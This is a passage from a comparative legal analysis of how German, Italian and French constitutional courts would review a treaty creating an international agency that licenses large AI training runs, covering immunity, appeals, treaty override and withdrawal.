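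The example treaty provides no appeals body. Suppose it also gives the agency immunity, as such treaties usually do, and the Munich administrative court therefore dismisses the company's suit. Like the patent owners, the company could not ask the Constitutional Court to overturn the refusal itself. It should instead challenge the German court rulings and, through them, the approval act, and argue that the government and the Bundestag are neglecting their duty to secure legal protection. A direct challenge to the approval act would usually come too late, because German law allows only one year after a statute takes effect.

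This company would have a much stronger case than the parents in Frankfurt. The defect is in the treaty itself, so the company would not need to analyse a series of past decisions. It would probably win, but it might still be unable to start training, because a ruling that only declared the refusal inapplicable in Germany would leave it without a licence. The court would also have to suspend the licence requirement, at least until the treaty provided a proper appeal. No decided case shows whether a court would do so.

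The drafters could prevent this by creating an independent appeals board. They could instead limit the agency's immunity and let companies sue it in the courts of the country where it has its seat, much as airlines could sue in Belgium. The 2018 decision confirms that a treaty may restrict or waive immunity. A court would probably let the board defer somewhat to the agency's scientific judgement, but the board would need the power to examine whether the evidence supported the refusal and to order a new decision if it did not.

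Some of that evidence might come from tests on another developer's model, and the results would be that developer's trade secrets. The Strasbourg court has held that parties need a real chance to comment on technical evidence that is likely to decide a case, particularly when the judges lack expertise in the field. The board could show the material to the company's lawyer and an outside expert under a duty of secrecy. A rule that withheld the material from them as well would be hard to defend.

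Interim relief is also difficult here, because suspending the refusal would allow the run that the agency considers dangerous. The board could permit a smaller run with testing along the way, or hear the appeal quickly. Speed matters because, with the threefold yearly saving in compute that Scher and colleagues cite, the company could match its planned model a year later with 10^26 operations and might no longer need the licence.

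If the board heard the appeal properly and rejected it, the company would have little chance of winning before the Constitutional Court. The company would have to show that the board fails applicants in general, which it could do only if it could read the board's other decisions. The treaty should therefore require the board to publish its decisions, with secrets removed.

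## Later laws that break the treaty, and withdrawal

A treaty can satisfy every test so far and later lose its support in parliament. Ten years after ratification, a new majority in the Bundestag may want to let German companies train large models without permission. It could pass a statute that contradicts the treaty, or Germany could withdraw from the treaty. For ordinary treaties, German constitutional law makes it easy to pass such a statute. The government decides on withdrawal, and parliament has no formal say.

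### The tax treaty with Turkey

The leading case is about income tax. Under a 1985 treaty with Turkey, which the Bundestag approved in 1989, Germany did not tax wages that its residents earned in Turkey. In 2003 parliament added a condition to such exemptions. From the 2004 tax year, employees had to prove they had paid tax in the country where they worked, or that that country had waived it. Parliament was thinking of people such as pilots, sailors and hauliers, whose wages are hard for any one tax office to trace. The rule applied "irrespective of" the treaty.

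A married couple challenged their German tax bill for 2004. The husband had worked in Germany and Turkey but lacked the proof that the 2003 rule required for his Turkish wages, so the tax office taxed everything. The couple lost in the lower court and appealed to the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court. That court had previously accepted statutes that override treaties, but in January 2012 it changed its position and referred the 2003 rule to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Fiscal Court argued that the rule of law obliges parliament to respect treaties unless it has a special justification for departing from them, and it saw no such justification for this rule.

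The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rule on 15 December 2015. Its *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) explain that a treaty approved under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law normally has the rank of an ordinary federal statute. If two statutes of equal rank conflict, the later one prevails. Article 25 ranks the general rules of international law above statutes, and one of those rules is that states must keep their treaties. But the court held that this duty does not raise every treaty clause to the same rank.

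Germany is still bound by the treaty in its relations with the other country. International law lets each state decide how treaties take effect at home, but the other country can still demand compliance or, failing that, compensation. After a serious breach, the other country can suspend or end the treaty.

German courts also try to avoid such conflicts by presuming that parliament does not intend to break a treaty. Where a statute can be read in several ways, they generally prefer a reading that fits Germany's obligations. If parliament wants to override a treaty, it must therefore make that clear, as it did in 2003.

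### The democratic argument and its critics

The court based its ruling mainly on the principle of democracy. Power in a democracy is temporary, so a newly elected parliament must be able to revise what earlier ones decided, within the limits of the constitution. Under Article 20(3), only the constitutional order binds the legislature, whereas courts and officials must also obey ordinary statutes. The judges added that parliament cannot end a treaty itself, so if it also could not pass laws that conflict with one, it would permanently lose part of its power to make law.

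Justice Doris König dissented, arguing that the majority had given parliament "carte blanche" to break treaties deliberately, and that the majority's view was outdated because states now depend on so many treaties. She would have weighed democracy against the rule of law in each case, considering the new statute's purpose and urgency, its effect on individuals, the consequences of a breach, and whether Germany could lawfully end its obligations. Parliament would first have to ask the government to renegotiate or end the treaty. It could override the treaty only if the government refused or if a lawful exit would take unreasonably long.

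The history of the Turkish treaty supports König. Germany could have given notice in 2003 or early 2004 but did so in 2009. A new treaty of 2011 lets it tax income that neither country has taxed. Negotiation therefore solved much of the problem that parliament had tried to solve by statute, though years later.

Giegerich (2016), in *Völkerrechtsfreundlichkeit “light”*, criticises the ruling more sharply. He points out that the ruling builds on a 1957 judgment about a treaty with the Vatican, which Hitler's government had concluded without an approval act. The parliament of Lower Saxony, which later departed from that treaty, had never consented to it, whereas in the Turkish case the Bundestag was breaking its own promise. Giegerich also doubts that parliament is as helpless as the court assumed, because a Bundestag majority can usually persuade the government it supports to end or renegotiate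 a treaty. If persuasion failed, he thinks parliament could pass a statute requiring the government to do so.

That last point considerably weakens the majority's argument, at least for treaties that Germany can leave within a year or two. The argument is stronger where Germany has no realistic way to leave. Paul (2023), in *Die Bindungswirkung völkerrechtlicher Verträge im Lichte des Grundgesetzes*, looks for a procedural solution, in which the requirements for a bill that would override a treaty depend on whether the government or members of the Bundestag propose it.

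The court may be less willing to let later laws override human rights treaties. It distinguished inalienable human rights from other international law, and Giegerich hopes this will protect the European Convention on Human Rights from a casual override. A treaty on licensing computing could hardly get the same protection.

### The rank of treaties in France, Italy and Poland

Article 55 of the French constitution gives a properly ratified and published treaty higher authority than statutes, if the other party also applies it. The Constitutional Council leaves the enforcement of this rule to the ordinary courts. Since 1989, both of France's supreme courts, one for civil and criminal cases and one for administrative cases, have been willing to disregard a statute that conflicts with a treaty, even if parliament passed the statute later.

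Article 117 of the Italian constitution requires the national and regional legislatures to respect international obligations. The Constitutional Court held in 2007 that a statute contradicting the European Convention on Human Rights is therefore unconstitutional, as long as the Convention rule itself complies with the constitution. An ordinary judge cannot ignore the statute and must refer it to the Constitutional Court.

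Article 91 of Poland's constitution gives a treaty precedence over conflicting statutes if parliament passed a statute consenting to its ratification. Under the same article, rules made by an international organisation apply directly and prevail over statutes if the organisation's founding treaty provides for this.

A German court would therefore be more likely than a French or Polish one to uphold a later statute allowing unlicensed training runs, unless Germany treats the agency's founding treaty differently from a tax treaty.

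### Statutes that transfer powers

There is good reason to think Germany would. The 2015 rule applies to treaties that do not fall under a more specific provision, "particularly Arts. 23 to 25", and the example agency falls under Article 24(1). The Federal Constitutional Court also said that parliament may give an organisation's law precedence over German law when transferring powers under that article. The court cited its *Solange* decisions on maize and mushrooms, which date from when Germany's membership of the European Community rested on Article 24(1).

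The scholarly debate has focused on tax and human rights treaties, but some of its arguments also apply to an AI agency. Starski (2025), in *Varying Degrees of Openness Towards the International and Supranational Legal Sphere*, writes that a statute cannot give an international rule a higher rank than its own. By that reasoning, the approval act could not protect the agency's decisions from a later parliament. But Starski attributes the precedence of EU law to Article 23 together with the approval acts, so a statute can give a rule higher rank when a constitutional provision supports it. Article 24(1) could provide that support for the agency's decisions. The 2015 order gives this reading some support, since it denies treaties a higher rank only where the Basic Law contains no provision that allows one.

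Giegerich asks whether Article 79(3) now also protects parliament's freedom to override treaties, since the court derived that freedom from democracy. If it did, parliament could never give an outside body's law precedence. The court has accepted such precedence for decades, so it probably did not mean to go that far.

The safest course is to include a clause in the approval act that gives the agency's decisions precedence over later statutes. If the Bundestag then passed a law allowing training runs of up to 10^27 operations without a licence, a developer in Munich probably could not rely on it while the approval act remained in force. Without the clause, a court might apply the 2015 rule, and the developer could start training, although Germany would be responsible to the other members for breaching the treaty.

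No court has ruled on what would happen if parliament repealed the approval act itself. A court that refuses to let one parliament permanently bind the next would find it hard to forbid repeal. Repeal would end the agency's authority within Germany, but Germany would still have duties to the other members until it left the treaty.

### Why a right to leave helps a treaty through review

If a state can take its powers back, its voters can still reverse the transfer. In the Maastricht judgment, the Constitutional Court noted that Germany could end its EU membership by a contrary act, even though the treaty had no end date. The Lisbon Treaty then added an express right to leave. In 2009 the court treated this right as evidence that the member states were still sovereign and that German membership depended on Germany's continuing will. In the CETA case, it made Germany's ability to end provisional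 application one of its conditions.

Germany's Constitutional Court has not required an exit clause in every treaty. In 2012 it accepted the Fiscal Compact, a treaty on budget discipline that has none. It reasoned that Germany was not irreversibly bound, because states can always leave by agreement with the other parties, or on their own if circumstances change fundamentally. France's Constitutional Council has been stricter about treaties that a state cannot leave.

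Relying on general international law is risky, however. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Loslösung vom Zwei-plus-Vier-Vertrag* (2026), a research note on the 1990 treaty that settled Germany's status at reunification, sets out how narrow the exits are. If a treaty has no exit clause and no end date, a state can leave on its own only in limited circumstances:

- The parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies it.
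- Another party has seriously breached the treaty, for example by violating one of its essential provisions.
- Circumstances outside the state's control have changed fundamentally.

The word "final" in the 1990 treaty suggests that its parties did not intend to allow withdrawal. Calling an AI treaty permanent would create the same difficulty for a government that wanted to withdraw. The government might argue that a breakthrough in AI was a fundamental change of circumstances, but the other members could reply that the treaty was made because everyone expected such breakthroughs.

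### Government or parliament

In Germany, the federal government decides on withdrawal. *Kündigung eines völkerrechtlichen Vertrages* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2018) explains that the Constitutional Court and most scholars do not extend parliament's right of consent under Article 59(2) to unilateral acts such as giving notice of withdrawal. In the 1984 missile case, the court held that giving parliament more influence over foreign policy than Article 59(2) provides would encroach on the executive's powers.

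Germany has left treaties on many subjects. It gave notice that it would leave a labour convention on fee-charging employment agencies in 1992, a tax treaty with Brazil in 2005, and a 1935 convention on women's work in mines in 2008. In 2014 the Greens asked the Bundestag to call for withdrawal from a nuclear agreement with Brazil, and in 2017 the Left Party asked it to do the same for Euratom, the European nuclear energy treaty. The Bundestag rejected both opposition motions.

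A minority of scholars wants parliament to have a say in withdrawing from treaties. Lange draws on a 2017 South African judgment that stopped the government from leaving the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, because undoing an act takes the same procedure as doing it. Lange thinks this should make German lawyers reconsider the existing case law, especially since parliament's role in foreign affairs has grown. He finds the British ruling that parliament had to authorise Brexit less useful, because it depended too much on the circumstances of that case.

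The argument is attractive in the case of an AI agency, because the Bundestag might spend months debating the treaty, perhaps even approve it by two thirds, and then have no vote when a chancellor decides to leave. But withdrawal brings powers back to Germany, so it does not threaten democratic self-determination in the way that a transfer does. The Constitutional Court would probably leave the decision to the government unless the approval act provided otherwise, and it is uncertain whether an approval act could validly do so.

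Withdrawal could also leave the treaty's rules in force in German law. Starski describes two theories of how a treaty takes effect there. Under the first, the approval act copies the treaty's rules into German law, where they can remain in force after Germany leaves. Under the second, the act requires German authorities to apply the treaty, so its rules lose their effect when Germany leaves. The court has never clearly chosen between them. Under the first theory, taken strictly, a German developer might still need a licence from an agency that no longer dealt with German companies. The approval act should therefore state that the licence requirement ends when Germany's membership does.

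### An agency that its members can leave

If the example treaty let any member leave on three months' notice, a German court would have little reason to fear a permanent loss of power. But a government whose leading developer had just been refused a licence could give notice and allow the training run once the notice period ended. Knowing this, the agency might hesitate to refuse companies from countries it needed to keep as members.

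A longer notice period would bind members more firmly. Under EU law, a departing state normally remains a member for two years after giving notice unless it agrees on an earlier date. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted this in 2009, so a two-year period would probably pass review there. It would also remove much of the incentive to leave over a single refused licence, because by the time the state left, the company refused could probably train an equally capable model with far less compute and might no longer need a licence. But leaving would still be worthwhile if the council had lowered the licensing threshold in the meantime.

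A treaty that allowed no exit would be harder to defend before constitutional courts, and it might not bind Germany more tightly. If there were no lawful way out, the Bundestag would have its best argument for overriding the treaty by statute. Even König would have allowed an override, after weighing the other factors, when no lawful exit was available within a reasonable time.

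## Passing review in Italy

Italy relies mainly on Article 11 of its 1948 constitution both for EU treaties and for other transfers of sovereign powers, whereas Germany has separate constitutional articles for the two. In Article 11, Italy renounces war as a means of aggression and agrees, on equal terms with other states, to the limits on its sovereignty needed for an order of peace and justice among nations.

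Italy wrote Article 11 of its constitution with membership of the United Nations in mind. As the legal scholar Mangione points out, Italy had no equivalent of Germany's Article 23, so its Constitutional Court interpreted Article 11 to cover European integration too. Parliament can therefore accept limits on sovereignty by ordinary statute, without a special majority or constitutional amendment. But the court does not let outside law override the constitution's supreme principles. Italian lawyers call these counter-limits, because they restrict the limits on sovereignty that Article 11 allows.

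### Equal terms and unequal votes

An AI treaty would probably serve a purpose that Article 11 allows. If a common market contributes to peace and justice among nations, an agency meant to prevent a catastrophe should too. The requirement of equal terms is harder to meet, because some proposals would guarantee the most powerful states seats on the agency's council.

The equal terms that Article 11 requires can hardly mean equal votes. When Italy helped to found the European Economic Community, the three largest members had four votes each in the Council and Luxembourg had one. Italy has no permanent seat on the UN Security Council, but in 2014 the Constitutional Court still treated Italy's duty under the UN Charter to obey the International Court of Justice (ICJ) as a limit on sovereignty that Article 11 covers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Italy ratified in 1975, five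 states may keep nuclear weapons while Italy accepts inspections.

Most of this is state practice rather than case law, and no known judgment has rejected a treaty because of unequal votes. A more workable reading of equality is that Italy may accept only rules that also bind the other members. The Constitutional Court read it roughly this way in 1973, when it argued that European regulations had to apply uniformly in every member state.

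On that reading, an agency could weight votes by population, financial contribution or computing capacity, as long as it used the same formula for every member. Permanent seats would probably also pass. A treaty that required licences from Italian developers but exempted American and Chinese ones would be much more vulnerable to challenge. The Italian government could cite the nuclear treaty, but the court is not known to have examined that arrangement.

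### Frontini, Granital and Fragd

The Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale) announced the counter-limits in *Frontini* (Judgment 183/1973), a dispute over import levies. Franco Frontini and several trading firms objected to paying agricultural levies that European regulations had imposed, because the Italian constitution allows compulsory payments only on the basis of a law. Courts in Turin and Genoa asked the Constitutional Court to review the 1957 statute that gave effect to the Community's founding treaty, according to the judgment published by the court.

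The court ruled against the importers, holding that Article 11 allowed Italy to give European regulations direct effect. Pinelli traces how far the court's view had moved since 1964, when it regarded the Community as a form of international cooperation and let later Italian statutes override the treaty. But the court added that Article 11 gave the Community no power to violate Italy's fundamental constitutional principles or inalienable human rights. If the Community ever claimed such a power, the court would review whether the treaty was still compatible with those principles. It would review the Italian statute that gave the treaty effect, since it had no authority over the regulations themselves.

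Before *Granital* (Judgment 170/1984), a judge who thought that an Italian statute conflicted with a European regulation had to refer the statute to the Constitutional Court. *Granital* made European law easier to enforce by letting ordinary judges disregard the statute themselves, although only the Constitutional Court could decide whether European law violated a counter-limit. Judges may not be free to do the same for an AI agency's decisions. The court does not let them disregard statutes that conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the Convention does not create a legal order whose rules apply directly in Italy. The agency's licensing decisions would apply directly, like EU regulations, but the court might still confine *Granital* to the EU.

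*Fragd* (Judgment 232/1989) concerned the EU Court of Justice's practice of sometimes declaring a regulation invalid only for the future, which meant that a company could successfully challenge an unlawful charge and still not get its money back. The Constitutional Court dismissed the referral as inadmissible, but indicated that this practice was hard to reconcile with the right to judicial protection. It later credited its judgment with persuading the Court of Justice to change the practice.

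In *Fragd*, the court showed that it was willing to examine a single rule as European judges applied it, whereas *Frontini* had seemed to be about an extreme and unlikely abuse of power. A complainant in Italy therefore does not have to prove a general decline in protection, which Germany's test of equivalent protection requires.

The constitution does not list the supreme principles. Its text protects only the republican form of government from amendment, but in 1988 the court held that amendments also may not change the essential content of the supreme principles. Parliament therefore could not amend the constitution to allow a treaty that violated one of them.

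### The claims against Germany

The court first refused to give effect to an international rule on these grounds in October 2014, in a case about Nazi crimes. Italyspractice's *CC Judgment 238/2014* gives the full judgment in English. The case began with three claims for damages in Florence. German forces had deported one man to Mauthausen in June 1944, and had seized another from a hospital in Verona and made him do forced labour. The third claim came from the heirs of a man who died in a camp at Kahla in Thuringia.

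States are normally immune from each other's courts for acts of government, including those of their armed forces. Italy's highest ordinary court, the Corte di Cassazione, made an exception in 2004 for international crimes, and Germany sued Italy before the ICJ. In February 2012 the ICJ ruled for Germany, finding no such exception in international law. It recognised that immunity might leave the victims without a judicial remedy and suggested further negotiations. The Corte di Cassazione then abandoned its exception, and in 2013 parliament passed a statute requiring Italian judges to dismiss such claims.

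The Florence court asked the Constitutional Court whether judges had to comply. The Constitutional Court accepted the ICJ's account of international law as binding on Italy at the international level, then examined how that law enters the Italian legal system. Article 10 of the constitution automatically incorporates customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as law. The court held that Article 10 does not incorporate a custom that violates a supreme principle.

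The Constitutional Court found a violation of Article 2, on inviolable human rights, read together with Article 24, on access to a court. Immunity may limit the right of access to a court if a public interest outweighs that right, but here the victims would lose it completely, since Germany had confirmed that they had no other judicial remedy. The judges saw no public interest that could justify this. In their view, immunity protects a state's governmental functions, and deportation, slave labour and massacres are not a lawful exercise of those functions.

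The court struck down the 2013 provision. It also invalidated the statute implementing the UN Charter, but only to the extent that the statute required Italian judges to follow the 2012 ruling in cases of war crimes and crimes against humanity. Italy's other duties under the Charter remained in force.

The judges hoped their decision might help change international law. Early in the twentieth century, Italian and Belgian courts had refused states immunity for commercial acts, and other countries followed. Duranti (2014), in *War Crimes, Constitution, International Law*, describes the 2014 judgment as a "dialogue" with the ICJ (the quotation marks are Duranti's), but the ICJ had already given its final judgment and had no procedure for answering an Italian court.

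### The compensation fund

Victims and their heirs went back to the Italian courts. By April 2022 they had brought at least 25 new cases, and judges had decided claims against Germany in at least 15 proceedings, according to Germany's second application to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), as summarised in the ICJ's *The Court suspends the proceedings in the case pending notification* (2024). Some claimants were trying to seize buildings in Italy that housed German cultural and research institutes and a German school. Germany asked the ICJ to prevent an auction of its property while the case was pending, as EAPIL's *Jurisdictional Immunities* (2022) reported.

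Italy responded the next day with an emergency decree that created a state-funded scheme to compensate victims of crimes that Nazi forces had committed in Italy or against Italians. Claimants could still sue Germany until June 2023, but those who won would collect from the Italian fund. The decree also required courts to close all proceedings to seize German property. Germany then withdrew its request for urgent measures.

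A judge in Rome doubted that parliament could end these proceedings, but in July 2023 the Constitutional Court (Corte costituzionale) upheld the decree in Judgment 159/2023. According to the court's press release, *The termination of enforcement proceedings against Germany for reparation owed to victims* (2023), the decree struck a reasonable balance between the victims' judicial protection and a 1961 agreement under which Germany had paid compensation for Nazi persecution. In the full judgment, the court emphasises that the fund pays the whole sum awarded, less any earlier benefits, within 180 days of an application. Claimants were arguably better off, since they no longer had to find German property they could lawfully seize.

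The court also limited its 2014 judgment to the stage at which a judge decides who owes what. At the enforcement stage, it accepted that international law protects property a foreign state uses for public purposes. Golia sees the ruling as an example of "diplomatic administration", in which a constitutional court adapts its reasoning to reach a result it wants, in this case the end of a long dispute.

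The dispute has not ended. In December 2024, the ICJ suspended Germany's case at Germany's request, pending proceedings in Italy. One remaining problem concerned Distomo, a Greek village where German forces killed 218 civilians in June 1944. A Greek court had awarded damages to the victims' heirs, who tried to collect about €49.6 million in Italy from money that Italian railway companies allegedly owed to Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway. The 2022 decree, as parliament amended it, also closed proceedings based on foreign judgments, but the fund did not cover crimes against Greeks in Greece.

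In April 2026 the Corte di Cassazione (2026) ruled that the heirs' proceedings could continue. In its view, closing them without an equivalent remedy would reduce the judgment in their favour to a theoretical statement. It therefore interpreted the decree as applying only to people with access to the fund. The result follows from the Constitutional Court's 2023 reasoning, but the interpretation is strained. The Corte di Cassazione called the decree's wording ambiguous, whereas the Constitutional Court had written that it unequivocally covered foreign judgments. The more orthodox course would have been to refer the decree to the Constitutional Court, which the public prosecutors had suggested as an alternative.

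The heirs may still get nothing from Deutsche Bahn, because a Rome court held in 2025 that the company is not liable for the German state's debts. An appeal against that decision was pending when the Corte di Cassazione ruled. The Brussels Times' *Italy* (2026) reported that Greek lawyers had warned that Germany might return to the ICJ or Italy might legislate again.

Italian courts also continue to rule against Germany. In November 2026, Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Sant'Anna di Stazzema* (2026) reported that a Florence court had ordered Germany to pay more than €1.18 million plus interest to the heir of a survivor of a 1944 massacre. Under the Corte di Cassazione's recent case law, claimants can collect such awards only from the Italian fund, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Nazi crimes, pay restitution fund but Germany can intervene* explains. Italy has thus protected German property at its own expense,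 but it has not restored Germany's immunity from suit. Facchinetti (2024), in *Immunità dalle misure di esecuzione, Fondo di ristoro per le vittime*, considers that immunity the most important open question.

### Taricco

The Constitutional Court handled its next major conflict differently. It concerned limitation periods, after which the state can no longer punish an offence. Complex tax fraud trials in Italy often ran out of time, because procedural steps could extend the period only slightly. In September 2015, in a case against Ivo Taricco and others, the EU's Court of Justice held that Italian judges had to disregard these limits if, in Tancredi's summary, the limits prevented effective penalties in a significant number of serious fraud cases affecting the EU's finances.

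This did not seem to violate defendants' rights under EU law. Paris (2017), in *The Italian Constitutional Court's preliminary reference in the case Taricco*, explains that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits retroactive crimes and penalties but, in the Court of Justice's view, allows a limitation period to be extended after the offence. In Italy, limitation periods are part of substantive criminal law, so the constitution's guarantee of legality applies to them. A statute must define them clearly, and they cannot be lengthened retroactively.

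In January 2017, the Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice what the 2015 ruling meant, rather than declaring that it had no effect in Italy. In its order, the Italian Constitutional Court (2017) suggested a way out, noting that the European judges had not required member states to give up constitutional rules that protect defendants better than the Charter does. Luciani, in *Intelligenti pauca. Il caso Taricco torna (catafratto) a Lussemburgo*, reads the order as a warning that if they did require this, the court would declare the Italian statutes implementing the EU treaties void to that extent. Verfassungsblog's *The Taricco Decision* (2017) called the order a last attempt to avoid a clash.

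The Court of Justice gave way in December 2017. *Path towards European Integration* reports that it upheld the duty to disregard the time limits in principle, but made an exception where doing so would violate the rule that the law must define crimes and penalties, either because the applicable law was too imprecise or because it was applied retroactively.

The Constitutional Court settled the dispute in 2018 with Judgment 115/2018. The two fraud cases before it involved conduct from before the 2015 ruling, so both courts agreed that the duty could not apply to them. But the Constitutional Court also held that the duty could never apply in Italy, as Canestrini Lex's *TFUE, statute of limitations and Italian legal principles* reports. The court reasoned that a defendant could not know in advance what a court would consider a "significant number" of cases. The Court of Justice had left national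 judges room to reach this conclusion, so Italy could protect its constitutional principle without openly defying EU law.

In the German case, confronting the ICJ gave the victims access to a court, but it left Italy in breach of an international judgment, and Italy eventually paid the victims in Germany's place. In *Taricco*, asking the Court of Justice first got the Constitutional Court what it wanted with few drawbacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because national judges can refer questions to the Court of Justice but not to the ICJ. But in 2014 the Constitutional Court could perhaps have given parliament time to create another remedy before refusing to apply the ICJ's ruling. The fund that the Constitutional Court approved in 2023 suggests that this was possible.

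### An agency immune from Italian courts

Suppose the example agency's treaty gives it immunity and provides no appeals body. The agency refuses a licence to a developer in Milan, who sues in Italy. A judge who doubted that the immunity was constitutional would refer the statute implementing the treaty to the Constitutional Court.

The developer could rely on Article 24. The Constitutional Court described a duty to provide a judge "to anyone, anytime and in any dispute" in a 1982 judgment, which it quoted again in 2014. That judgment and the later rulings on compensation suggest that the agency's immunity is acceptable only if the developer has an adequate alternative.

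The agency's best reply is that the 2014 judgment concerned crimes against humanity and left other international obligations intact. Refusing a licence is the kind of official function that immunity is meant to protect, and losing a business opportunity is far less serious than deportation. But the agency is not a state. *Judicial Decisions*, a note in the Italian Yearbook of International Law, reports that the Corte di Cassazione denied immunity to an association of the Order of Malta, partly because such bodies lack the territory traditionally associated with sovereignty. The agency's immunity would therefore probably have to come from its treaty, and the Constitutional Court can review the statute that gives the treaty effect.

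If the developer had no remedy at all, the court would probably find the immunity unconstitutional, though no court has decided a case close enough to confirm this. It would most likely strike down only the part of the statute that gave effect to the immunity and leave the rest of the treaty in force in Italy. The developer could then sue, but an Italian judgment would not oblige the agency to issue a licence. Claimants probably could not seize property the agency used for its official work. Italy would also be in breach of the treaty.

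A compensation fund would only partly solve the problem. It could compensate a company whose equipment an inspector had damaged, but a developer refused a licence would still need a body that can overturn the refusal. *Fragd* suggests that a successful appeal must help the developer who brought it, not just improve the procedure for future applicants.

Under *Taricco*, if Italy made unlicensed training a crime, prosecutors could not apply a lowered threshold to training runs completed before the change, and the law would have to make clear how developers should count computing operations. The case also suggests that it would be useful to let Italian judges ask any tribunal the treaty created how to interpret the treaty before they ruled on a counter-limit. The tribunal would then have a chance to resolve the conflict first.

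## Passing review in France

When France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) objects to a treaty, France must in effect amend its constitution before it can ratify. France can amend almost anything in its constitution except the republican form of government, though not while its territory is under threat, so the Council's objection is not a veto. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution rules out many more amendments. France may therefore be able to approve, with a larger majority than usual, a transfer of powers that no majority in the Bundestag could approve.

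### Referral and amendment

A treaty is reviewed under Article 54 of the constitution only if politicians refer it, which they don't have to do. Companies and ordinary voters cannot refer one. Opponents can also challenge the statute that authorises ratification, as members of the National Assembly did in 1991 with the Schengen convention on open borders.

*The Conseil Constitutionnel's Jurisprudence on 'Limitations of Sovereignty'* (2021), a survey of the case law, describes this review as taking place after parliament has approved the treaty, but it can come earlier. The president and prime minister referred the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) to the Constitutional Council in December 1998, before parliament had authorised ratification, and the Council ruled 29 days later.

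Article 89 governs constitutional amendments. Both chambers must first pass the same text, so the Senate can block an amendment. The amendment then goes to a referendum, unless it began as a government bill and the president submits it to the two chambers sitting together. They can adopt it with three-fifths of the votes cast, which is 555 votes if all 577 deputies and 348 senators vote, and fewer if some abstain.

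France amended its constitution for each of the following treaties and then ratified them.

| Treaty | Council's decision | Amendment | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht | April 1992 | June 1992 | About 11 weeks |
| Amsterdam | December 1997 | January 1999 | Almost 13 months |
| ICC statute | January 1999 | July 1999 | Five and a half months |
| UN protocol on the death penalty | October 2005 | February 2007 | Just over 16 months |
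| Lisbon | December 2007 | February 2008 | Under 7 weeks |

A finding of conflict can still block a treaty if parliament does not amend the constitution. In 1999 the Council found that the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages conflicted with the constitution, partly because the charter gave specific rights to groups of speakers. The Senate rejected an amendment in 2015, which left France unable to ratify the charter.

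### The three grounds of conflict

The Council's decision on the failed European constitution, *Traité établissant une Constitution pour l'Europe* (2004), gives the test in its settled form. France must amend its constitution before ratifying a treaty that does any of the following:

- contains a clause contrary to the constitution;
- calls into question rights and freedoms that the constitution guarantees;
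- infringes the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty.

Lawyers can check the first two against the constitution's text. The third is much harder to apply because the constitution neither contains the phrase nor lists the conditions. In 1985 the Council appeared to name three of them: the state's duties to ensure respect for the Republic's institutions, the continuity of the nation's life, and citizens' rights and freedoms. It examined the same three duties in 1991 because deputies challenging the Schengen convention had relied on them, but it did not turn them into a general definition.

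The 2021 survey calls the results rather arbitrary. It reports that the minutes of the 1985 deliberations show no real intention to define sovereignty, and it quotes the legal scholar Andrea Hamann, who considers the whole formula an accident, a mistake that became settled case law. According to the survey, the decisions share only a formal factor, which is how much freedom of action France keeps.

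The criticism of the formula seems fair, but drafters can still learn from that common factor that it matters whether other states can outvote France on a sensitive issue and whether France can leave. The uncertainty also does less harm than it would in Germany, because a French government can get an answer before it is bound.

### Majority voting in the EU treaties

The Council found that three parts of the Maastricht Treaty conflicted with the constitution. The single currency would take monetary and exchange-rate policy away from France, and from 1996 governments would decide by majority which foreigners needed visas. The Council held that both changes affected the essential conditions of sovereignty. The treaty also let citizens of other EU states vote in French municipal elections, which conflicted with the constitution's rules because municipal councillors help to elect the Senate.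 The constitutional amendment allowed these citizens to vote and to become councillors, but not to become mayors or help choose senators.

The Amsterdam Treaty allowed governments to switch decisions on asylum, immigration and border controls to majority voting after five years, without asking national parliaments to ratify the change. The Constitutional Council therefore required France to amend its constitution before ratifying the treaty.

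In 2004 the Constitutional Council explained more fully when a treaty requires a constitutional amendment, and it repeated the reasoning for the Lisbon Treaty in 2007. In matters inherent in national sovereignty, a treaty requires an amendment if it replaces unanimity with majority voting and so deprives France of the power to oppose a decision. A treaty also requires one if it gives decisions to the European Parliament, which the Council described as "not an emanation of national sovereignty", or if it removes France's power to act on its own initiative. These rules apply even if the EU already had some authority in the field. An earlier amendment covers only the transfers and voting rules in the treaties that it mentions.

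The 2012 fiscal treaty passed review without a constitutional amendment because it gave states a choice. They could write its balanced-budget rule into binding and permanent provisions, preferably constitutional ones, or ensure compliance in some other way. The Council held that the first option would require France to amend its constitution, but that the second, carried out through an institutional act (a statute that ranks between the constitution and ordinary statutes), would not. Drafters of an AI treaty could likewise specify the result and let each state choose the legal means.

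The example agency's council can lower the licensing threshold against France's vote. France would have to amend its constitution to accept this if licensing large training runs is a matter inherent in national sovereignty. No decision settles whether it is. Ordinary economic regulation probably is not such a matter, but the example treaty also covers military training runs, and the Constitutional Council would very likely treat defence as one.

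### The International Criminal Court

The most useful decision for an inspection treaty is the one on the ICC, *Traité portant statut de la Cour pénale internationale* (1999). The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but is meant to act only when national courts are unwilling or unable to.

Most of the ICC's statute caused no difficulty. The Council accepted the definitions of the crimes, the lack of a time limit for prosecuting them, and the safeguards for defendants. It also accepted that the ICC could take over a case when a state deliberately shields a suspect, because states must perform their treaties in good faith and the statute defined these situations exhaustively and objectively.

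The Council even waived reciprocity, the usual French condition that other parties also apply the treaty. It reasoned that a court protecting fundamental human rights must bind each member regardless of what the others do. An AI treaty could not count on the same waiver, because states would accept limits on their own developers largely in return for limits on developers elsewhere.

Three parts of the statute conflicted with the constitution. The first denied immunity to presidents, ministers and members of parliament, whom the French constitution protects in different ways. The second could have forced France to surrender someone protected by a French amnesty or time limit on prosecution, even if the French courts were willing and able to act. The third concerned investigations on French soil, for which the Council distinguished three situations.

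Under paragraph 36 of the decision, the ICC may ask France for help, such as questioning a witness or searching a building, and French authorities then act under French procedure. If a fundamental principle of French law forbids the measure, France can refuse it in that form but must consult the ICC about alternatives. France can also withhold evidence that affects national security. The Council found that these rules protected the essential conditions of sovereignty.

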